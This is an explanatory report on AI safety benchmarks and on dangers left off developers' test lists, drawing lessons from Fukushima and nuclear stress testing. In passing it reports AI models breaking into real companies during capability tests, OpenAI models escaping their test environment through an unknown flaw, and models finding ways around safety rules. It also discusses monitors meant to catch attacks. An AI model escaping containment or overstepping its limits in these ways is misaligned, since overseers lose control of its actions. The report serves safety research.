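In the most recent case, testing worked as developers hope it will. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies promptly told the US government, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

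The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

Testing models' cryptographic skill before release is partly meant to give defenders time to act. Anthropic was already doing this in June, when it shared an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, with its designers, as it explained when it published the result. So a list of capabilities to test can also draw attention to a danger. Outsiders can't tell whether a planned test or more open-ended research led to the December findings, but either way people were looking in the right area.

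Cryptography has also long relied on passed tests. According to the joint statement, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This is probably the best method available, but each failed attack showed only that the attackers of the day could not break the system. When a system was later broken, the weakness had been in its mathematics all along.

### How many benchmarks look for new hazards

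These four cases became public because somebody found a problem, so they can't show how often evaluations miss one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and sorts them by whether people were aware of the danger and whether they understood it.

| Danger that the benchmark tests | Benchmarks | Share |
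|---|---|---|
| Known and understood, such as a fixed set of jailbreaks | 170 | 81% |
| Anticipated but not well understood | 33 | 16% |
| Documented in other research but rarely treated as a safety problem | 5 | 2% |
| Unforeseen | 2 | 1% |

The two benchmarks in the last row show that a search for unforeseen dangers can succeed. Such searches have found problems including behaviour that gets worse as models get larger, and groups of models that follow one another like a herd.

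Yu and colleagues warn that the emphasis on known dangers could create unwarranted confidence. That is plausible, but they counted benchmarks, which are usually fixed tests, rather than money or staff time. Their count could therefore miss a red team that spends a month looking for surprises but never publishes a benchmark. The figures also don't mean that known dangers make up 81% of the risk. Stelling and colleagues provide some independent support, because they assessed companies' safety frameworks rather than benchmarks and gave near-zero scores to the companies' plans for finding unknown risks.

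Even for known dangers, the benchmarks leave a lot out. Of the 210, 166 rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

A pass rate also ignores how often the dangerous situation comes up. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

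They apply this correction to Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Although these scores look similar, hateful or toxic requests were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. Out of every 100,000 requests of all kinds, the model is therefore estimated to fail to refuse about 1 about self-harm and about 7 that are hateful or toxic. The correction assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the test requests.

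### How much risk lies off the list

Nobody knows how much of a model's risk lies outside its developer's list. Invented numbers can still show why the answer matters.

Let c be the share of the initial risk that the list covers. Let r be the share of this listed risk that the developer removes through testing and the safeguards that follow. If the initial risk is 1 and nothing else changes, the residual risk is

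R = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)

With c at 70% and r at 95%, the listed risk falls from 70% of the original total to 3.5%. The unlisted 30% is unchanged, so 33.5% of the original total remains, and about nine tenths of that is unlisted.

| What the developer does | Listed risk | Off-list risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Removes 95% of the listed risk | 3.5% | 30% | 33.5% |
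| Removes 99% of the listed risk | 0.7% | 30% | 30.7% |
| Removes 95% of the listed risk and a fifth of the rest | 3.5% | 24% | 27.5% |

In this example, the suite removes two thirds of the total risk, but improving it further achieves little. Going from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of the remaining listed risk but lowers the total by only 2.8 percentage points, while cutting the off-list risk by a fifth lowers it by 6 points.

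That doesn't settle how the developer should spend its money, because a danger nobody has described may be much harder to reduce. In this example, removing about 9% of the off-list risk would do as much good as going from 95% to 99% on the list, so the developer should compare the costs of the two.

The answer also depends on how much of the initial risk the list covers. If it covered 95%, removing 99% of the listed risk instead of 95% would lower the total by 3.8 percentage points, while cutting the off-list risk by a fifth would lower it by only 1. The two are equally good when the list covers about 83%. A developer who is confident of covering more than that has a decent argument for perfecting its existing tests, but would need a reason for that confidence.

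### When a suite would do net harm

The formula assumes that testing leaves the off-list risk alone. Now let the suite multiply that risk by k, which is above 1 if good results make people careless. The residual risk becomes

R = c(1 − r) + k(1 − c)

The developer would be better off with no suite if R came out above 1, and this happens when

k > 1 + cr / (1 − c)

If the list covers 70% of the risk and the developer removes 95% of that, complacency would have to multiply the risk from everything off the list by a factor k of about 3.2 to cancel out the benefit. If the list covered only 20%, a k of about 1.24 would be enough. More accurate tests would hardly help in that case. Even if they led the developer to remove all of the listed risk, the threshold would rise only to 1.25.

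Whether evaluation suites do more harm than good depends mostly on how much of the danger developers have identified. The less they have identified, the less complacency it would take to outweigh a suite's benefits.

Even without complacency, k could rise because a pass often leads a developer to release a model, which exposes many more people to dangers that nobody tested for. The GPT-4o update reached an enormous number of users partly because its results looked good. If a model would have stayed in the laboratory without a pass, k could easily exceed 3.2. But developers often release models that they have hardly tested, and this formula ignores the benefits of release.

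Other effects push k below 1. Testers notice things they weren't looking for, and a safeguard against one danger may stop another. Anthropic built the cyber filters on its released models to stop people from using the models for attacks. When it ran those filters on the first three break-ins, it found they would have blocked all three, even though no user had asked for an attack on a real company. Anthropic had left the filters off to measure what the models could do.

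Being better than no suite at all is also a low bar, so a developer that already has a suite might instead ask whether more work on it is worthwhile. In the 70% example, going from 95% to 99% does net harm if it raises the off-list risk by more than about 9%. Moving a few good people from open-ended investigation to refining familiar tests might raise it that much. This seems a more realistic worry than the whole suite being harmful.

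### How to measure the multiplier

Counting incidents would not be enough, because the count could hardly distinguish a k of 1 from a k of 3. In the 70% example, 90% of the residual risk is off the list even when k is 1 and nobody has become complacent. If k were 3, the share would be about 96%. Out of 20 equally harmful incidents, one would expect about 18 from outside the list in the first case and 19 in the second.

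A better test would be an experiment in which researchers plant an unlisted fault in a copy of a model and ask several teams to decide whether to release it. Half the teams, chosen at random, would see a page of good scores on the listed dangers. If 60% of those teams missed the fault, compared with 40% of the others, seeing the scores would have multiplied the rate of missed faults by 1.5, which is between 1.24 and 3.2. The experiment would measure only the effect on reviewers' attention, and the teams might be unusually alert because they knew researchers were studying them.

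Researchers could also compare what happens when developers change their lists. In 2025, OpenAI dropped manipulation from its list and Google DeepMind added it. If a list directs attention, staff time and testing on manipulation should have fallen at OpenAI and risen at Google DeepMind. To see whether a new category draws effort away from unlisted dangers, researchers would also need to know where Google DeepMind found the staff. Both companies changed in many other ways that year, so this one pair wouldn't prove much, but developers revise their frameworks often enough to provide more comparisons.

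Companies could also record staff warnings about unlisted problems, and note whether the people who overruled them relied on good scores. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is in effect one entry in such a record. To estimate k, researchers would need many more entries, including warnings that were false alarms and launches where nobody had good scores to cite.

Most of this information is private, but outsiders can get some of it. METR's agreement to investigate the break-ins at Anthropic, for example, covers a wide range of test records and lets employees share confidential information. A study of complacency would also need information about budgets, staffing and the reasons behind release decisions.

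## How nuclear engineers analyse accidents beyond the design basis

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's east coast. The plant lost nearly all its electricity, and three of its six reactors melted down. Three years earlier the owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated that a tsunami about as high as the one in 2011 could reach the site. After the accident, regulators in Europe and the United States asked plant owners what would happen if conditions became worse than the designers had assumed.

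Engineers use stress analysis to see where and how a plant fails. In the analysis, they worsen the conditions past the design basis or assume that the plant has lost a safety function.

### From three metres to fifteen

The 1966 permit for Fukushima Daiichi's first reactor was based on a tsunami height of 3.1 metres above the local reference sea level. TEPCO took the figure from tide records of the 1960 Chilean tsunami at a port 50 kilometres away. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* gives the later estimates.

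| Year | Basis | Height above reference level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide records of the Chilean tsunami | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | What happened | Flooding up to 15.5 m |

The estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about where an earthquake could happen. The Japan Trench, a deep fault zone, runs past Fukushima, but there was no record of a large earthquake in that stretch, and the standard method left it out. None of the 145 simulations TEPCO ran with this method in 2002 included an earthquake there, so running thousands more would not have helped. In 2008 TEPCO tested a government research body's proposal that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could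 happen anywhere along the trench, and the highest estimated water level at the site rose to 15.7 metres.

The gap in the records was weak evidence because the records covered only a few hundred years. An event that happens on average once every 1,000 years has about a 67% chance of not happening in any given 400-year period (0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67).

TEPCO responded to the 2008 result with further study. Japanese utilities asked the engineers' society to review its method in 2009, and TEPCO set up a working group on tsunamis in 2010. But TEPCO added no protection against the higher wave while the studies went on. It said this was because no such earthquake was on record off Fukushima, other utilities and public bodies accepted the standard method, and evidence of a great tsunami in the year 869 needed more research. The regulator never formally reviewed TEPCO's results from the standard method,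 and the licence still assumed 3.1 metres on the day of the accident.

These are all reasons to doubt that the wave would come. TEPCO could have examined separately what such a wave would do, which mostly required a plan of the site.

### The cliff edge

| Height of the ground | What stood there |
|---|---|
| 4 m | Pumps that brought in seawater for cooling |
| 10 m | Main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 |
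| 13 m | Main buildings of reactors 5 and 6 |

A wave of six or seven metres would have threatened the pumps, but the main buildings would have stayed dry, along with the batteries and the generators that didn't need seawater. A wave slightly above ten metres could enter the buildings of four reactors and flood much of their electrical equipment at once. Such a sharp increase in damage from a slightly higher wave is called a cliff edge. The earthquake also lowered the ground by about two thirds of a metre, so the edge was at roughly 9.3 metres when the wave arrived.

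An engineer needs to know what happens beyond a limit as well as how far away the limit is. The plant's margin against flooding looked large, because the ground at reactors 1 to 4 was more than 60% higher than the 2009 estimate. Its margin against shaking was smaller. At reactor 2, the shaking in one direction was about a quarter stronger than the revised design value, yet the IAEA found no indication that it had caused notable damage to safety equipment. The switchgear could not withstand any water, whereas the buildings could withstand somewhat more shaking than their designers had planned for.

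Several earlier events had pointed to the danger. In 1991 a corroded pipe at Fukushima Daiichi leaked water into the room that held reactor 1's emergency power system. A storm surge flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at a plant in Madras.

### How the plant lost its power

The earthquake cut the power lines to the site. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About 40 minutes later the sea walls held back a first wave of four to five metres, but a second wave went over them ten minutes after that.

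The site had 13 emergency generators, and a single flood disabled 12 of them. Seawater destroyed the pumps that cooled most of the generators. Three were air-cooled, but at two of these the water ruined electrical panels in a basement. The third, at reactor 6, kept running, and operators used it to save reactors 5 and 6.

TEPCO had planned for a loss of alternating current, the ordinary supply from power lines and generators. Batteries were supposed to power instruments and valves with direct current for eight hours. But the flood also disabled the batteries or their connections at reactors 1, 2 and 4 within about 15 minutes, and the operators of reactors 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level or the pressure. TEPCO had based its accident guidelines on the assumption that alternating current would return soon and that direct current would always be available. According to the IAEA,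 this was typical of international practice.

At reactor 1, the operators prepared a route for pumping in water with fire-fighting equipment in good time. These pumps work only at low pressure, and the valves that would have lowered the reactor's pressure needed control power and compressed air. The backup therefore depended on the power supply whose loss made it necessary. The core was damaged about four to five hours after the tsunami, and the first water went in after about twelve. A drill that began without AC or DC power would probably have exposed this dependence.

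The other two reactors lasted longer. Reactor 3 had battery power for about two days, and its core began to melt after about 43 hours. At reactor 2, a steam-driven pump designed to run for at least four hours ran for about 68 hours without electricity, and melting began after about 76 hours. With suitable equipment and a rehearsed plan, people might have used that time to restore cooling.

### What the inquiries said about belief in safety

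Several inquiries traced the accident to a belief that it couldn't happen. The IAEA described a "basic assumption" in Japan that plants could withstand rare and extreme events, which discouraged staff from questioning the level of safety. A panel appointed by the Japanese government found that utilities and officials had been "bound by a myth of nuclear safety", as reported in Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*. Parliament's commission blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", according to DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012).

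*The myth of absolute safety* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015), an article about a private inquiry, explains how a belief in absolute safety could prevent improvements. The industry had promised complete safety to win public acceptance, so a company that strengthened its plant or rehearsed for a severe accident would have been admitting that the promise was false.

A ten-year follow-up by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) connects the myth to what it calls "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator anticipates as many events as it can and sets requirements for each, and the company meets them. The commission contrasts this with rules that set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents, and let the company decide how to meet it.

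Fukushima is better evidence than Three Mile Island that a list can draw attention away from dangers outside it. TEPCO already had the higher tsunami estimate, and one of its stated reasons for waiting was that the accepted method gave a lower one. Money, public relations and a weak regulator also mattered, and their separate effects can't be determined from the inquiries. In 2007 an IAEA mission told Japan's regulator that the country had no legal rules on beyond-design-basis accidents, because officials considered preventive measures sufficient. The mission suggested that Japan needed some, but no further work followed.

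### The European stress tests

Within two weeks of the accident, European leaders called for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the European Union, and Switzerland and Ukraine joined in. Plant owners did the analysis, national regulators checked it, and experts from other countries had assessed the results by April 2012. The review had four parts.

1. Confirm the design basis. The owner states which earthquake and flood the plant must withstand, explains where the figures came from, and checks that the plant as it stands today meets them.
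2. Raise the load. The owner makes the earthquake or flood steadily worse until the plant loses a safety function, then records the level at which this happens, what fails first and whether there is a cliff edge.
3. Assume the loss. The owner takes away outside power, then the normal emergency generators, then any further backup. It also takes away the sea or river that carries off the plant's heat, first alone and then together with the power. Nobody has to explain how the plant got into this condition. The owner works out how long the fuel would survive and what staff could do in that time.
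4. Examine accident management. The owner assumes that fuel is already melting and asks whether staff could still protect the containment, with roads blocked and several reactors in trouble at once.

The second and third parts are the stress analysis. A table of results for Fukushima Daiichi might have looked like this. The times are from the real accident, and the remedies are illustrations.

| What the analyst assumes | What goes wrong | Time until core damage | Possible remedy |
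|---|---|---|---|
| Water above 10 m | Generators, switchgear and batteries flood together | Depends on what survives | Watertight rooms, or equipment on higher ground |
| No alternating current, batteries working | Cooling lasts only as long as the steam-driven pumps and the batteries | About 43 hours (reactor 3) | A portable generator to recharge the batteries |
| No current of either kind | Operators can't read instruments or open valves | About 4 to 5 hours (reactor 1) | Spare batteries and bottled air for the valves |

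The second and third parts of the stress tests had no pass mark. A large enough flood would overwhelm any plant, so an owner couldn't fail by finding out how large. This probably made it easier for owners to be frank. It also meant somebody still had to decide which weaknesses were worth fixing.

The European Commission summarised the results in October 2012. It found no technical reason to close any plant, but at four reactors the operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or the main source of cooling. An ordinary design-basis analysis could easily fail to show this, because it assumes the emergency generators will work. In France, the utility EDF created a rapid response force that can bring people and equipment to a damaged plant, and it installed an extra, better-protected diesel generator at each reactor. The Commission estimated that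 improvements across the EU would cost between €10 billion and €25 billion.

### The American "patchwork"

The NRC appointed a task force of senior staff in March 2011 to review the Fukushima accident. Four months later its report, *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011), concluded that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and that American plants could safely keep running. But it called the rules on beyond-design-basis events a "patchwork".

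The NRC had added these rules one at a time. It adopted one for reactors that fail to shut down after a disturbance, the danger Epler had raised in 1969. In the 1980s it adopted another for a "station blackout", in which a plant loses all alternating-current power. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 it required plans for fires and explosions that destroy large parts of a plant. Each rule addressed one danger and left the list of design-basis events unchanged. The companies' guidelines for managing a melting core remained voluntary.

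Miller and colleagues, who were NRC staff, also reported that the agency gave much more attention to design-basis events than to severe accidents. Its inspectors paid little attention to voluntary measures because they had no requirements to inspect against. The effect on safety is less clear. Inspections after Fukushima found that companies had implemented the voluntary guidelines unevenly, but the task force did not conclude that the guidelines would have failed in an emergency.

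The task force's first recommendation was to bring the scattered rules together into an "extended design basis", supported by probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC's staff made a much smaller proposal in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1* (Satorius, 2013), suggesting a new category for such events that would mainly guide how the NRC wrote future rules. Satorius expected "modest" gains in safety and warned that a new process for finding unlisted events could divert resources from more effective work.

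The commissioners disagreed even about this, as the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014) shows. Kristine Svinicki opposed the proposals. She thought the existing approach of adding rules case by case had worked well, and she pointed out that the NRC had underestimated the cost of some earlier changes by orders of magnitude. George Apostolakis thought the proposals did too little. He wrote that existing programmes had found some important events, but that a more systematic search would be a significant improvement. He also objected that the new category came with no guidance on which events belonged in it. He wanted more analysis of individual sites, since even two sister reactors at Indian Point in New York differed in the level and causes of their risk.

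Svinicki's point about cost is hard to dismiss. Her defence of the case-by-case approach is weaker, because regulators who add rules this way often wait for an accident or an attack to reveal the next case, although the NRC adopted its blackout rule without waiting for a blackout to cause a meltdown.

### Portable equipment and the 2019 rule

The most visible American change began before that vote, in March 2012, when the NRC ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling caused by an extreme natural event. The industry's programme, called FLEX, has three stages. A plant first relies on its installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. Staff then connect portable pumps and generators kept on the site. Finally, more equipment arrives from two national centres, in Memphis and Phoenix.

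The order required companies to show that staff could keep the fuel cool and the containment intact after a plant lost power. Companies did not have to list every way that could happen. Connection points matter as much as the pumps, because a pump is useless if its hose doesn't fit or if the only connection is under water.

In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to turn these requirements into a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155. They disagreed about how severe a flood or earthquake the portable equipment must survive. After Fukushima, the NRC had told plant owners to recalculate these hazards with modern methods, and at many sites the new figures were higher than the design basis. The staff's draft would have required owners to account for the new figures, but the majority removed that requirement. The final rule required reasonable protection against natural events as large as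 those in the original design basis, and left the recalculated hazards to reviews of individual plants.

The majority could argue that these reviews were already under way and that many owners had made changes. But the two dissenting commissioners, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, had the better argument on the logic of the rule. Portable equipment exists for events that exceed the design basis, so if a flood slightly above the design basis can disable it in storage, it has the same cliff edge as the equipment it is meant to replace.

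### Design extension conditions

The IAEA took a more systematic approach in its 2012 design standard, which added a class of accidents called design extension conditions. These are worse than design-basis accidents, but designers must still plan for them and keep any release of radioactive material within acceptable limits. Some involve no serious damage to the fuel, such as a blackout in which the emergency generators also fail. Others involve a melting core, and the designer has to show that the containment would still confine the radioactive material.

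Engineers can analyse design extension conditions with realistic assumptions and without assuming that one more component fails. This is sensible, because these conditions are already so severe that more pessimistic assumptions might show only that nothing can be done. But it means that showing a plant survives a design extension condition is weaker evidence of safety than showing it survives a design-basis accident.

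NRC commissioner Apostolakis quoted the standard's instruction that designers identify these conditions using "engineering judgment, deterministic assessments and probabilistic assessments". Some countries already had similar classes. Miller and colleagues noted that Finland had one category for design extension conditions and another for severe accidents, and that France had two "risk reduction" categories.

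### Sorting events by yearly frequency

In a newer American method, developed mainly for advanced reactors, analysts use the risk assessment to classify events, sorting its event sequences into bands. The NRC endorsed industry guidance on the method in 2020.

| Class | Expected frequency at one plant |
|---|---|
| Anticipated events | Once in 100 years or more often |
| Design-basis events | Between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years |
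| Beyond-design-basis events | Between once in 10,000 and once in 2 million years |

The analysts then compare each sequence's frequency and radiation dose with a target that allows smaller doses for more frequent events. To define the design-basis accidents for the licence, they recalculate the design-basis events with only the most reliable safety equipment working. They mostly exclude sequences rarer than once in 2 million years, but still check for a cliff edge, meaning a sharp rise in consequences just past that cutoff. Part 53, the licensing route affirmed in 2026, similarly combines fixed limits with risk measures.

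According to the IAEA, a trial calculation by TEPCO in 2006 put the frequency of a tsunami above ten metres at between once in 100,000 years and once in a million years. TEPCO did not treat this as a real estimate, and it may well have been much too low. Even that frequency falls in the third band, so a company using the bands would have had to analyse how the water would flood the buildings and calculate what would happen next.

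But if TEPCO's lower figure had been ten times smaller, an analyst relying on it could have left the wave out of the analysis. The method therefore requires analysts to consider how uncertain each frequency is, and to look at the class above or below if the uncertainty range extends into it.

### What the extra analysis costs and achieves

People still choose which events to make more severe. The European tests examined earthquakes and floods in detail because Fukushima had just suffered both. The planners of New Orleans' flood defences excluded some historic hurricanes from their calculations as outliers, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the 'Design-Basis Event'*. The article also warns that people misread the chosen standard. They assume a levee built for the "100-year storm" will keep them safe for a century, but such a storm has a 1% chance of coming each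 year, and so about a 26% chance of coming at least once in 30 years.

Extra requirements can also waste money. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required roughly 120 actions at each plant. Miller and colleagues found that the agency had adopted some of them without a structured review and later removed them because they brought no substantial benefit. The task force tried to avoid repeating this by considering only weaknesses connected with the Fukushima accident. That was a reasonable way to save effort, but it ties the new requirements to the last accident.

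The benefit of portable equipment is very hard to measure. Suppose a country has 100 reactors and each would suffer core damage once in 20,000 years on average. The country should expect one such accident every 200 years, or every 400 years if portable equipment halves the risk. The chance of seeing no accident in the next 20 years is about 90% without the equipment and 95% with it, so 20 years without an accident would provide almost no evidence about whether the money was well spent.

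Owners can instead measure parts of the response, such as how long a crew takes to connect a pump in the dark or how many hours the batteries actually last. If fuel damage would begin after five hours, a crew that needs three hours has a two-hour margin, while a crew that needs six would be too late, whatever caused the blackout. These measurements show whether the response could work in time, but not how often a blackout will happen.

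### Assuming the loss without asking why

A risk assessment normally starts with causes. Let f₁ to fₙ be the yearly frequencies with which the listed causes would cut a plant's power, let f_u be the frequency from causes that nobody has listed, and let q be the chance that losing power leads to core damage. The yearly frequency of core damage from lost power is then

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ + f_u) × q

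Suppose the listed causes together cut the power once in 10,000 years and the unlisted ones twice, and that q is 50%. Core damage would happen 1.5 times in 10,000 years. If the owner removes one cause that makes up half of the listed total, the figure falls to 1.25. If the owner instead lowers q to 10% by buying portable pumps and training people to use them, it falls to 0.3. Most of that improvement comes from preventing core damage after power losses whose causes nobody has identified, and the owner doesn't need to know f_u to get it.

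This works only if the new protection survives whatever cut the power. In reality q depends on the cause. It may be 10% after a grid fault and nearly 100% after a flood that also sweeps away the portable pumps. This is why the stress tests raised the load as well as assuming the loss, and why the argument over the 2019 rule mattered. Engineers can reduce the problem by storing equipment in different places, giving it different sources of power, and checking what each backup needs to work.

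Engineers also have to choose which functions to assume are lost, but there are far fewer functions than causes. According to the IAEA, every nuclear accident comes from a failure of at least one of three functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, and containing radioactive material. Three Mile Island lost cooling. Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986, lost control of the reaction and had no containment vessel. Fukushima lost cooling and then containment. A newly discovered fault or a larger tsunami would add a cause without changing the three functions.

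Engineers could use the same method on other systems, possibly including AI services, if they can name a few functions that would have to fail in every serious accident and have some way to find out what happens after each one fails. Nuclear engineers can calculate how fast a core heats up without water, so they know whether a crew has five hours to respond or less than one.

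## Proposals to analyse AI dangers outside the list

Several researchers have proposed ways for AI developers to analyse dangers that their threat scenarios leave out. Bloomfield and Rushby, as well as Touzet and colleagues, use terms from nuclear engineering. Others propose similar methods under different names, drawing on general risk assessment, terrorism insurance or crisis planning. The papers mostly offer designs and few results, so much of the case for these proposals depends on how well the original methods worked in other fields.

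### Two types of resilience

Bloomfield and Rushby divide resilience, a system's ability to recover from a shock, into two types. Type 1 is resilience to design-basis events and threats. Engineers often manage this well by duplicating parts and designing the system to tolerate faults. Type 2 is resilience to everything beyond the design basis, including threats that people knew about but dismissed, such as the tsunami TEPCO had calculated, and threats nobody had thought of.

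A company may protect itself against surprises by adding resources and making its systems more varied and interconnected, but this costs more and can make those systems worse at handling the listed events. For example, a developer may be able to afford either one excellent monitor trained on the listed attacks or two cheaper monitors that work in different ways, but not both.

| Defence | Listed attacks missed | Unlisted attacks missed |
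|---|---|---|
| One excellent monitor | 1% | 80% |
| Each cheaper monitor alone | 15% | 50% |
| Both cheaper monitors, if they fail independently | 2.25% | 25% |

The single monitor would do better in tests on listed attacks, but the pair misses fewer attacks overall if more than about 2% of real attacks are unlisted. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't simply assume that different components fail independently. They have little doubt that variety makes a system more reliable, but think it is very hard to show by how much.

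Their practical advice is for engineers to plan for four states of a system:

1. It works properly, and engineers try to keep errors out.
2. It contains an error, and the design corrects it without interrupting the service.
3. The error has spread, but the system fails in a safe way, and people restore it.
4. The failure has done harm, and people carry out a recovery plan.

This planning produces a way to recover from each state, whatever caused the failure. It can't help with irreversible harm, such as the loss of secret information, so Bloomfield and Rushby want analysts to separate those cases from the recoverable ones.

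They also recommend guards, separate and simpler components that check what the main system does. A reactor's protection system monitors a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and does not need a detailed model of the core. An AI developer could similarly monitor a model's network connections and use of passwords without understanding its reasoning. Anthropic's cyber filters, which would have blocked its first three break-ins, are roughly this kind of guard.

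The advice leaves open how much Type 2 resilience is enough. A developer can count the listed attacks that a system survives, but not the unlisted ones.

### Pass marks and probabilities together

Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model how each hazard could lead to harm and estimate the likelihood and severity. Independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the results with limits it had set in advance to decide whether the developer may release the system. For the very worst harms, the proposal also includes a fixed requirement that the developer prove the harm can't happen.

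Other industries combine deterministic requirements and probabilistic assessments in different proportions. Aircraft makers have to show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rare that is. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding, does not accept probabilistic assessments as evidence because nobody can verify them. Submarine engineers do use such assessments for hazards with no track record, such as lithium-ion battery fires.

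Touzet and colleagues admit that the fixed half is unworkable for current AI models, for three reasons:

- A general-purpose model can do so many things, including things its developer did not expect, that nobody can write a complete and stable list of accidents.
- A model may find a way around a safety rule, so even a well-defined limit may not hold.
- Nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of an AI system, or say which measurements would warn of them.

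They propose more research into AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically, and into methods for understanding how existing models reach decisions. Until that research succeeds, regulators would have to rely mainly on probabilistic analysis.

Requiring a probability of zero also goes further than most industries do. The engine rule guarantees that an aircraft survives one particular failure. Bloomfield and Rushby give less than one failure in a billion hours as an example of a target for critical systems. A proof would also cover only the harms written into its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby examined a leading proposal of this kind, "Guaranteed Safe" AI, and concluded that it explicitly covers three of the eight steps in safety engineering. It leaves out hazard analysis, which they consider one of the steps most prone to failure. So a proof, like a list of design-basis events,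 could miss hazards that nobody identified.

Developers can already apply fixed cases to the ordinary equipment around a model, for example by checking whether a test environment has any connection to the internet. These checks can still miss unknown flaws, such as the one OpenAI's models used to escape their environment in July 2026.

### A risk assessment in bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have turned the method into a workbook for developers, outside evaluators and regulators. They take it from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, but describe hazards and pathways instead of design-basis events. A team works through these steps:

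1. Choose one feature of the AI system from a structured list. The list covers the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and settings through which it acts, and the parts of society it could harm.
2. Imagine that feature at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible.
3. Write out the chain of events from the feature to the harm. Consider a system that succeeds at something harmful as well as one that fails at something useful.
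4. Place the harm in one of six bands of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and in one of nine bands of likelihood. The highest likelihood band starts at odds of one in ten, and the lowest is beyond one in a trillion.
5. In the more thorough versions, check how features might interact and how harm might spread through society.
6. Compare estimates that team members made separately, discuss the reasons for large differences, and keep the highest estimates that remain.

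The workbook then produces a summary of the highest risks, a grid that counts all the scenarios, and a log of the reasoning. In 2025, an early version was in its first user tests.

The second step is the closest these proposals come to raising the flood level until a plant fails. Wisakanto and colleagues use it to look for levels at which a small improvement in one feature makes a different kind of harm possible, which a nuclear engineer would call a cliff edge. A plant owner can calculate where water at a given height would go, but the AI team has to use its judgement.

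Looking for interactions is valuable because most evaluation suites test abilities one at a time, but the work grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a team could examine every pair but would have to choose among the larger groups. The break-ins at Anthropic needed at least three conditions together: a skilled model, a live internet connection and a prompt stating that there was no connection.

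The summary reports the highest risk found so that milder results don't dilute it, but this hides how risks add up. If fifty independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same amount of harm, the chance that at least one of them does is about 5%. A reader who saw only the highest risk would think the chance was 1 in 1,000. Readers can correct this with the information in the grid and the log.

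Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the estimates are subjective, that examples in the workbook may limit what assessors think of, and that no method fully deals with unknown dangers. They defend breadth by arguing that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is reasonable, though they have yet to show that different teams using the workbook would reach similar answers.

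### Pricing disasters that have not happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeatedly estimating the losses from imagined AI harms, as American insurers already do for terrorist attacks. A government terrorism insurance programme sends insurers a detailed scenario and asks what it would cost them. One scenario, from 2024, described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

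An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or part of a government, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe involving AI. A separate group of experienced underwriters estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do, and also tracks real incidents. The agency combines their estimates with earlier ones, publishes the story and the revised figures, then writes another story.

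Each story moves an event from the dangers that nobody has imagined to those that somebody has. Carpenter and colleagues show what an analyst who skips this exercise would miss:

underestimate of yearly loss = Σ (1 − πₖ) × λₖ × ξₖ

Here λₖ is the average number of times catastrophe k happens per year, ξₖ is the average loss each time, and πₖ is the share of this danger that the analyst would have noticed anyway. If a catastrophe happens once in 100 years and costs $50 billion, the expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who notices a fifth of that danger underestimates the loss by $400 million a year.

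The formula may make the exercise look better than it is, because its result depends on the underwriters' estimates being correct. Carpenter and colleagues also consider errors in the size of the loss, but assume these average to zero. They separately discuss what would happen if anxious underwriters exaggerated a disaster so much that a regulator blocked a useful technology. Their main protection is to keep the writers and underwriters apart, so that the people judging a story have no stake in it and can call it absurd.

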